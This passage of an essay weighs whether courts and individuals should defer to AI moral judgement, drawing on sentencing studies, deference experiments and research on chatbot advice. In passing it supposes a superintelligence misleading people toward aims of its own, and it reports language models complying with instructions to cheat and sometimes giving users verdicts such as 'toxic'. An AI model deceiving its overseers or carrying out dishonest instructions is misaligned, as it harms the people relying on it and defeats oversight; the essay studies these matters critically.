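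If the merciful judge was right and the correct sentence was two years, the model is four years off, while the judges are off by 3.6 years on average. The model is now less accurate than the judges, although none of the sentences has changed. And if mercy can mean giving someone less than they deserve, six years might be the deserved sentence and two years a permissible one, so no single figure can serve as the benchmark.

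A defender of the study could point out that nobody knows whether the tenth judge was merciful. The judge might have been careless, or might have favoured the defendant for a bad reason, and the ten numbers would be the same. But this also means that nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the judge made an error. The study also removed one good reason for the judges to disagree. They all worked from the same fictional cases, so none could question a defendant and learn something the others had missed.

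Averaging can also produce a view that nobody holds, such as the 5.6 years in the example. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed to share a moral hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

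A similar problem arises with parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared three models' recommendations with human decisions in 150 cases and found agreement in 56 to 68 per cent of them. The models leaned towards rehabilitation, which the researchers call a bias. It is a bias if the human decisions gave rehabilitation the right weight, but the comparison cannot show whether they did.

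### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, which covered an early version of the paper, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

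The study measured perceived expertise, as its title says. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that raters who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about at length, and that it is wrong to assume their average judgement is more reliable than his. Ratings may also reward good writing. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had found that American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

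In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less, and used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and laypeople. Raters who didn't know the source found the model's advice about as useful as Appiah's, and when they had to choose, they preferred it 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, too close to even for such a small group to show a real preference.

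This is better evidence, because experts are harder to impress with fluent prose. But the experts rated how useful the advice seemed, and a persuasive answer to a hard moral question can seem useful and still be wrong. Terwiesch himself told Scientific American that someone persuasive enough can convince people that their ethical advice is good.

The dilemmas in these studies also come with the details already selected, because a reader who writes to an ethicist has picked out what seems to matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can make that selection themselves. They first used 12 published dilemmas and asked 590 people to compare six models' answers with the best answers from laypeople. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of five measures, which included weighing considerations and spotting missing information.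 But when the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed morally relevant details with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. But the experiment resembles a judge's work more than an advice column does. The 20-year-old's illness might appear in one line of a long file, and an adviser that reasons very well about illness when someone mentions it may still miss that line.

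### Replacing one's judgement or adding to it

If a system is more accurate than a judge, the judge could rely on it in two ways. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons. Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is a further reason, often a weighty one, to consider alongside the user's own.

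The main argument for replacement is based on the system's track record. If a source reliably outperforms someone, any compromise between its view and theirs risks being less accurate than its view alone. In the earlier example, the 80 per cent judge should follow the 90 per cent adviser whenever they disagree, if the judge knows nothing else about those cases.

But the judge may know something else. Suppose that in a few cases the judge has talked to the defendant's doctor, which the system cannot do, and that in these cases the judge is right 95 per cent of the time while the system is still right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the judge is right is

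(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

A judge who lets the system's output replace their own reasons will follow it even when they are 95 per cent sure it is wrong, and in those cases they will usually decide wrongly. A judge who adds the output to their evidence can follow the system in ordinary cases and their own view in those cases. The improvement depends on the judge being right 95 per cent of the time when they feel that sure. Overconfident judges may do better if they always defer, which is the best reply available to someone who thinks the output should replace the judge's reasons.

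Lange proposes that users should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these circumstances:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

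In everyday cases this is closer to replacement than the name "total evidence" suggests, because a user who finds none of these circumstances simply defers. However, the user has to stay alert to notice them, and Lange thinks this will help experts keep their skills. Lange also warns that a system's record may impress people so much that they assume it already accounts for their own reasons. For example, a judge might assume that a risk score allows for the defendant's illness.

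Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference. Those that come close include medical imaging tools that do one narrow job and have gone through rigorous clinical validation. It is harder to see how anyone could validate a system for moral questions in the same way.

### Checking a moral track record

A hospital can check an imaging tool because later tests show which patients had cancer. A court can check a risk score only partly, because it never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done outside. But no later event will show whether 48 months was the right sentence for a 20-year-old defendant.

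Developers tend to compare a system's moral answers with people's answers. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a professional ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) applied to the possible responses, and said which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict its trainer's answers, and even perfect predictions would not show that the trainer was right.

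Averaging the answers of many ethicists would give a broader standard, but it would count a lone dissenter as mistaken, just as the judges' average did. Developers can avoid this by testing a system only on cases where nearly everyone agrees. A system that fails such a test is unfit to give moral advice, but passing is weaker evidence that it would advise well on disputed cases, which are often the ones people want help with.

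The same doubts apply to human judgement, as Sliwa argued against McGrath. But doubts that apply equally to people and the system are not evidence that the system is better, which the accuracy argument needs.

### One mistake in 100,000 cases

A single accuracy figure also does not show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100,000 defendants' cases all depend on whether a certified illness should shorten a sentence, and judges decide each case independently with a 90 per cent chance of getting it right. They will misjudge about 10,000 defendants, and almost certainly between 9,500 and 10,500.

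Now suppose one system decides all the cases and has a 90 per cent chance of answering the question correctly. It gives everyone the same answer, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it wrongs nobody and a 10 per cent chance that it wrongs all 100,000. The expected number of people wronged is 10,000 either way, but only the system could wrong every sick defendant in the country.

Scattered mistakes are also easier to notice. If two defendants with the same illness receive different sentences, the lawyer for the one with the longer sentence can cite the difference on appeal. If a system gives every sick defendant the same sentence, there is no discrepancy to raise suspicion, and a second opinion from the same system is worthless. But once somebody finds a fault in the system, one correction can fix it for all later cases, whereas a mistake that hundreds of judges make for different reasons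 is much harder to correct.

Judges' mistakes are not fully independent either, because judges receive similar training and apply the same laws. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf see the American move to sentencing grids, which often prescribed severe penalties, as a key cause of mass incarceration. Under the federal guidelines, for example, an offence at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first-time offender and 41 to 51 months for someone with a long criminal record. If these terms are too long, they are too long for everyone sentenced under them, even though no computer is involved.

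Courts could try to reduce the risk by consulting several systems, but this only helps if the systems make different mistakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which different models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Unlike people, the models were also systematically biased when answering yes-or-no questions. The agreement between models in *Comparing AI and Human judges* is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because models with the same bias will agree when they are wrong.

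### From a probability to a verdict

Even a perfect estimate of risk does not tell a court what to do. Take the decision whether to detain someone before trial. To keep things simple, suppose that the only benefit of detention is preventing an offence, and the only cost that counts is detaining someone who would not have offended. Let *p* be the probability that the person will offend if released, and suppose that preventing one offence is worth *k* needless detentions. Detention then does more good than harm when

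*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If preventing one offence is worth one needless detention, the court should detain people whose risk of offending is above 50 per cent. If it is worth three needless detentions, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If preventing four offences is worth one needless detention, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

The invented risk formula gave a 20-year-old a 57 per cent chance of rearrest and a 40-year-old a 33 per cent chance. Three courts could all treat these figures as chances of offending (rearrest is only a proxy) and still reach different decisions because they set *k* differently. A court that sets *k* at 1 will detain the 20-year-old and release the 40-year-old, one that sets it at 3 will detain both, and one that sets it at a quarter will release both.

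Choosing the value of *k* is a moral judgement, and the value should presumably be higher for murder than for shoplifting. A developer could work out which value best fits judges' past decisions, but this would only show how judges have traded liberty against safety, which may not be how they should. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think it wrong to lock people up for what they might do, however likely it is.

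A supporter could ask a language model to choose *k*, but its answer would be a moral judgement, and a good forecasting record would be no evidence for it. The evidence would have to come from studies of moral advice, such as the one by Dillion and colleagues. If such studies showed that the model's moral judgement was better than a court's, Enoch's argument about minimising the risk of wronging others would support deferring to it. At present, accuracy is a strong argument for using good forecasts but a much weaker one for letting a system decide what to do about them.

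### The best proposals for relying on machines

Some supporters accept that people must supply the values. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf propose an algorithm that includes every relevant sentencing factor and gives appropriate weight to aims such as rehabilitation, deterrence and protecting the community. They argue that this could make sentencing more transparent and predictable than human judges do. Designers could also exclude factors that discriminate, directly or indirectly, against minorities. Under this proposal, society would settle questions like the value of *k* openly and in advance, whereas a judge may settle them differently in each case without saying so.

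Bagaric and Wolf want computerised sentencing to do more than reproduce today's sentences, many of which they consider far too harsh. They hope it would prompt people to rethink the aims of sentencing, as they say happened when American courts moved from broad discretion to prescribed penalties, but this time on the basis of proportionality and evidence about what punishment achieves. They admit that a new procedure does not guarantee better law. The precedent is also discouraging, because the earlier change brought longer sentences, and the "tough on crime" politics they blame for this could influence an algorithm's weights too.

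The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an artificial moral adviser for individuals. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) describe it in *Rage against the authority machines*, the user chooses a framework of values, within limits that moral experts have programmed in, and the adviser recommends actions that fit that framework. It also checks for biases and warns users when they are about to fall short of their own aims. Someone who wants to help others as much as possible may give to a local charity because its cause is moving, even though the money would do more good elsewhere. The adviser could gather the missing information and point out the bias.

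An adviser that works from the user's own values avoids much of the difficulty about moral accuracy, because it only has to be good at working out what those values imply. In Howell's terms, the deference is derivative. But the advice can be no better than the values. Landes and colleagues object that such an adviser works well only for people who already have the right values, and gives them little reason to reconsider. A judge who had never thought that illness should matter would get recommendations that ignored it, except where the experts' limits required otherwise.

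The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes furthest, with a principle of epistemic deference to a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives the principle as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human ones.

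If these beliefs include moral ones, the superintelligence would be better than any court at reaching verdicts as well as making predictions, because it would also have a better idea of how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one offence. The principle also doesn't depend on the ratings and benchmarks that make the evidence about present systems hard to interpret.

Two difficulties remain. First, great intelligence may not bring moral knowledge. Weizenbaum's worry about alien intelligence would still apply, and people who think there are no moral facts will doubt that a superintelligence could know any. Second, people would have access only to what a superintelligence told them, which might differ from what it believed. Even a system with true beliefs could have reasons to mislead if it had aims of its own, and people who knew much less would struggle to detect this. The principle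 applies "whenever feasible", and deferring to such a system may not be feasible in the relevant sense until somebody can check that it is honest.

### Advisers that supply reasons

Landes and colleagues think that moral advisers should generally not issue verdicts. They distinguish authority machines, which give users instructions they are expected to follow, from inspiration machines, which help users see for themselves. An authority machine tells a diner to order the vegan pizza. An inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose it over the steak, or explain some moral theory relevant to the choice.

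They worry that people who rely on authority machines will lose moral skills through lack of practice and, if the machine stops working, will be no better at making moral decisions. They favour the kind of "Socratic" adviser that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed, which questions users instead of instructing them.

Inspiration also depends less on the adviser's reliability. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her go back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. She doesn't need to trust the colleague, because she can check the statistics herself. A system could prompt the judge to consider whether the 20-year-old's age should count in favour of a longer sentence, or draw attention to the doctor's letter. If the judge then sees why the sentence should be shorter,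 nobody needs to have established the system's moral track record.

A system that is good at producing persuasive reasons can still produce them for a bad conclusion, and a judge who finds them convincing will believe they reached that conclusion independently. Landes and colleagues note that an inspiration machine works only if people treat its output as something to think through, and a judge with 30 cases to hear in a morning may treat a list of considerations as a ruling. Judges who do think the reasons through will sometimes reach different conclusions, so this kind of adviser provides less of the consistency that made machines attractive.

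## How far people defer to algorithms in practice

An adviser's reasons help only if people think them through, and Lange's conditions for deference help only if people pay attention to how good an adviser's past advice has been. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do either.

Agreement with a machine is poor evidence of deference to it. Suppose a judge would reach the same result as a program in 70 of 100 cases without seeing its recommendations, and in 76 after seeing them. Although the two now agree in most cases, the program has changed only 6 decisions, a fifth of the 30 on which they would have differed. The judge may have changed even those 6 after reading the program's reasons and finding them convincing, which would not be deference. To find deference, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the advice, and whether they changed their decisions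 because of the reasons or because of the recommendation itself.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments designed to separate the two. All the participants lived in the UK, and all the advice came from GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants read four sentences of advice on each dilemma, then marked on a slider what the person should do. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for others. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

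Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. This effect did not differ significantly between advice attributed to the philosopher and advice attributed to the model. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. With about 47 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in persuasiveness, but it found no evidence that people's lower trust in the model made them less influenced by it.

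The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants first answered a dilemma unaided, so the researchers could measure how far each person's answer later moved. They then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

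Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read sensible-looking advice on it, which the researchers presented as AdviceAI's. People moved towards this advice by an average of 18.5 points. This probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers had picked the two dilemmas partly for how well the advice on them had worked in the first experiment. Having seen the potted plants made no detectable difference to how far people moved, although they did say they would be less willing to follow the useless version in future.

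One explanation is that people ignored the adviser and judged the advice on its merits, which would not be deference. The third experiment tested this on 663 people, using only selfish advice. One group read the recommendation with its original reasons. A second read it without reasons, padded with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

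The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Recommendations with good reasons moved them roughly 10 points, judging from the reported averages, but the difference from the bare recommendation was not statistically significant. Recommendations with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this reversal in their preregistered plan, so they advise caution about it. They conclude that people follow a machine's moral recommendation when it seems good enough, checking only for obvious signs that something is wrong.

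That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment allows another explanation. The neutral restatement repeated that someone online might pay $300, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. Participants who read this again just after a recommendation to take the money may have given the extra $100 more weight in their own thinking. They would not be deferring on Howell's definition, because the advice would have prompted their belief without sustaining it. The result counts more clearly against inspiration machines. If good reasons add so little to a bare recommendation, most participants cannot have made much use of them.

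### When explanations make a difference

A Russian experiment seems to show the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people give an answer after hearing a group agree on a wrong one. The 165 participants faced 18 trolley-type dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of these, they heard answers that contradicted the majority choice of a control group.

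One group heard these answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from what they believed was an AI system, though an experimenter was playing recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the same voice add a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option preserved more lives. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the voice that gave justifications and 1.56 with the voice that gave none. The difference between the first two scores was not significant.

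The paper's description of its index does not fit the researchers' interpretation of the result. The paper describes the index as the distance between a participant's answers and reference answers derived from the control group. But the actors and the recordings contradicted the control group, so a small distance should mean that a participant resisted them. The researchers' interpretation makes sense only if they measured distance from the scripted answers instead. Until they clear this up, the result is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers.

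If their interpretation is right, the two sets of results still need not conflict. The British participants read advice many people would find reasonable, whereas the Russian participants heard answers most people reject. Someone who checks only whether advice seems good enough will accept reasonable advice without an explanation but question a strange answer. An explanation may then persuade them to accept the strange answer too. In interviews, people who had heard unexplained answers called the system a soulless machine or guessed that its developers hadn't finished training it. Some of those who heard explanations credited it with knowing moral principles.

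The type of dilemma is a less likely cause of the difference. Landes and colleagues mention a separate experiment by Krügel and colleagues, published in 2026, which used a sacrificial dilemma and also found that adding a justification made ChatGPT's advice no more persuasive. A better test would vary both how acceptable the advice is and whether it comes with reasons, with the same participants and measure.

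The Russian experiment also distinguished outward agreement from real change by having participants say their answers aloud and write them on a private form. Among those who faced the human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard the AI's explanations. People often pretended to agree with the group but had little reason to pretend to a machine. This suggests that any influence the AI's explained answers had on participants was sincere. It doesn't show that participants understood the reasons, since mentioning an ethical principle can also make an answer sound expert.

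### Two weeks later

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 124 people over three weeks, because an answer given minutes after reading advice may not last. They built one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, and another to argue from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the models a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

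The researchers measured each inclination separately, using a method called process dissociation. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other half it would not, and both theories reject the act. Let *C* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *I* the share the person rejects when they disagree. The two scores are then

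*U* = *C* − *I* and *D* = *I* ÷ (1 − *U*)

where *U* is the utilitarian inclination and *D* the deontological one. Suppose someone rejects 9 acts out of 10 when the theories agree and 6 out of 10 when they disagree. Then *U* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If the person later rejects 9 and 4, *U* rises to 0.5, while *D* falls only slightly, to 0.8. The person has become much more willing to accept harm for a greater good, with little change in the aversion to harm.

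Each model raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological model's influence had faded significantly but not disappeared, and the decline in the utilitarian model's influence was too small to distinguish from chance.

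Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the models' arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so people may also have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not mentioned, including legal assisted dying, mandatory vaccination and restrictions on owning guns. The deontological model increased participants' deontological inclination, which in turn reduced their stated willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect. The experiment shows that a model's influence can spread to new questions, but not that it lasts, because participants rated the policies in the same session as the discussion.

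Whether the lasting change counts as deference depends on what people retained. Some may now see for themselves why a rule against harming people matters, which Hills would count as a gain in understanding. Others may hold a view supported only by a half-remembered conversation, which Knutzen finds disappointing. Researchers could help tell these groups apart by asking participants to explain their answers in their own words and then judge a new case where the same reason applies.

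### Disliking machines and agreeing with them

According to Venerina and colleagues, Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm's advice even though it outperformed human forecasts on average. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it tends to be stronger for subjective or moral questions. By contrast, Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people preferred an algorithm's estimates to other people's for objective tasks. Researchers on aviation and medicine also describe automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it properly against other information.

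In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) looked at how aversion relates to agreement. The researchers, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models. They then asked 153 other people whether they agreed with each answer and whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, with a small bonus for correct guesses. Participants guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71 per cent when they came from people and the newer one.

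Participants agreed more with people's answers when a scenario had no moral stakes. In the most personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers. But in all types of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had.

People may reject a moral judgement because it comes from a machine, but they may also assume that a judgement came from a machine because they dislike it. Participants tended to reject cost-benefit reasoning, and the researchers suggest that they may have expected machines to favour it. The first experiment by Landes and colleagues helps separate these explanations because the researchers assigned the labels themselves. The AI label did not make the advice significantly less persuasive. Together, the results suggest that aversion to machines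 affects what people say about them more than how they respond to specific advice.

The moral Turing test measured only agreement, because participants never gave their own answer for the machine to change. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows influence, which could have come through understanding or deference. The comparison between good reasons and no reasons comes closest to isolating deference, but it concerns laptops and used cars. A person who follows a machine on a small matter might not do so when deciding whether to leave a marriage.

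### Asking a chatbot who is right

People ask language models about their marriages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to believe falsehoods, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

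The second of these is closest to moral deference. The researchers call it "value judgment distortion potential", and they say it arises when users delegate moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. They rated it in four levels:

- *None*: the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- *Mild*: users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep authority over the judgement.
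- *Moderate*: users regularly treat it as an arbiter, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- *Severe*: users systematically hand over moral judgement, for example by saying that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the rest. No researcher read the conversations. Anthropic reports rates of roughly 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe. The 7,883 moderate or severe cases made up about half of one per cent of the sample.

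That is rare, but many of the conversations counted raised no moral question. About 40 per cent of all the conversations involved software development. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. A rate for conversations in which a user faced a moral choice would be more informative, and would surely be higher than 1 in 210. The absolute numbers are also large. At the same rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 48,000 severe cases and 476,000 moderate ones.

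The ratings are also approximate. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human one. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation as moderate when a person would call it mild and still be within one level. The 1 in 210 figure may therefore be some way off in either direction.

In the moderate and severe cases, users usually asked the model for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they seldom argued with the reply. The model sometimes answered with labels such as "toxic" or told users to leave. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Developers who train models on such ratings may be rewarding them for giving verdicts.

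Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. But they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, which someone who hadn't noticed their values shifting would not do. They also say that deference is not in itself disempowering, since a person may knowingly hand over a judgement and still end up with one that fits their values. So the study gives a fair idea of how often people ask Claude to judge for them, but it cannot establish how often they go on believing what it tells them, or why.

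### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about a longer-term effect she calls moral deskilling. Factory workers lost craft skills when machines took over the work that had built those skills. Vallor argues that moral skills also depend on practice, so people who no longer have to make certain decisions may become worse at making them. A judge who no longer has to work out how an illness should affect a sentence might, after ten years, have trouble noticing that the illness is relevant.

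Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of a skill disempowering when people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars need not be disempowering, since few people need it now that they have satellite navigation. Moral judgement does seem to be a skill whose loss is disempowering, because someone who has lost it cannot easily tell when a machine's advice is wrong.

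There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. Lyu and colleagues followed people for longer than most researchers have, but they measured which answers people gave, not how well they reasoned. A proper test would compare how well people who had relied on a moral adviser for months, and similar people who had not, solve unfamiliar problems alone. If the first group did worse, Vallor would be right about them. They could also do better, as students sometimes do after working with a good tutor.

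The worry is more pressing because good reasons persuaded people hardly more than no reasons did. People still practise moral judgement when they work through an adviser's reasons, but only checking that the advice isn't absurd exercises a much smaller skill.

### Virginia judges and the young defendant

Some evidence about judges comes from real sentencing decisions. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to send low-risk offenders to alternatives such as probation. Sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative for anyone who scored below a cut-off, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

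In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) used the cut-off to measure the recommendation's influence. Offenders just below the cut-off are much like those just above it, but only those below get the lenient recommendation, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges therefore responded to the scores, but unlike Judge Joe, who always follows his program, they gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

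The judges tended to depart from the recommendations by being lenient with young defendants, who received high scores because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Compared with older defendants, those under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences would have lengthened by 53 per cent. The actual increases were about a quarter as large, at 4 percentage points and 12 per cent.

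This leniency would have protected the invented 20-year-old. The judges were still using the algorithm's prediction, and they seem to have accepted that young defendants were more likely to reoffend. But they seem to have refused moral deference by rejecting the idea that this risk should lengthen the sentence, because of the long tradition of treating youth as a reason for less blame.

It also changes how to interpret earlier research on judges' mistakes. One simulation suggested that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. Such estimates assume that a judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old has misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac argue that the judge may have had a different aim. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they again describe systematic departures that suggest judges had other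 objectives.

Discretion also had drawbacks. The researchers found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and the overall imprisonment rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores influenced judges most, partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

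A later study of Virginia was more favourable to the tools. Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes work led by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. A recommendation of leniency raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because they also counted high-scoring offenders.

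The two studies are harder to reconcile on reoffending. Ho found that about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when both the tool and the judge favoured an alternative to jail, compared with 25.7 per cent when the tool favoured an alternative but the judge chose jail. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But the judges may have jailed people who showed signs of trouble that the score missed, in which case the higher figure would be evidence that they had spotted real risks. Stevenson and Doleac avoid much of this problem by comparing offenders around the cut-off, and they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

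Ho also found that judges were less likely to follow a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black. Black offenders received alternatives to jail 6 per cent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations also widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Anyone who wants judges to keep the discretion that let them spare young defendants has to consider that it also let them treat Black defendants worse.

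A judge who follows a recommendation may not be deferring to it. The judge may already have thought release was right and now feel safe enough to order it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A low score offers some protection, since the judge can point to it if the person reoffends. This may explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell on average after the state introduced risk scores, even though the scores could only justify longer sentences for them. Albright likewise argues that recommendations change decisions partly by changing incentives, as well as by supplying information.

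RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore pretrial recommendations, so risk assessment tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention. Overreliance is not the usual complaint about them in American courts. Judges have their own views about punishment and the authority to act on them, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel often do so because they don't have a view of their own.

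### Handing over the dirty work

People can also hand a decision to a machine without believing that it judges better. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could cheat by reporting a six.

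When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one, about 75 per cent were honest. In another version, they could set a goal without spelling out the lie, by choosing a point between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and only 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

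These participants knew what they wanted and used the machine to get it without quite saying so, which is different from deferring to its moral judgement. In Howell's terms, the machine contributed nothing to their beliefs, yet it changed their conduct far more than the advice in the other experiments did. A court or a welfare office could do the same by telling a system to cut costs and letting it select whose benefits to stop.

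The researchers also compared how people and language models responded to written instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, people complied 42 per cent of the time and language models 93 per cent. In a tax evasion task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat on the particular task reduced their compliance with instructions to cheat, though usually not to zero.

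## Whether someone must answer for the decision

Anyone who tells a machine to cheat has to defend that instruction if others discover it. It is harder to say who should defend a machine's output when nobody has cheated and the output is correct.

Suppose that 48 months is the right sentence for the sick 20-year-old. In one courtroom, a judge hears the defendant, reads the doctor's letter and settles on 48 months. In another, a system produces the same figure for an identical case and a clerk reads it out. Several philosophers and lawyers think the second defendant still has a complaint, though they disagree about what it is. Some versions of the complaint would rule out sentencing by machine altogether, while others would only restrict who may design the machines.

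### Recognition from someone who grasps what is at stake

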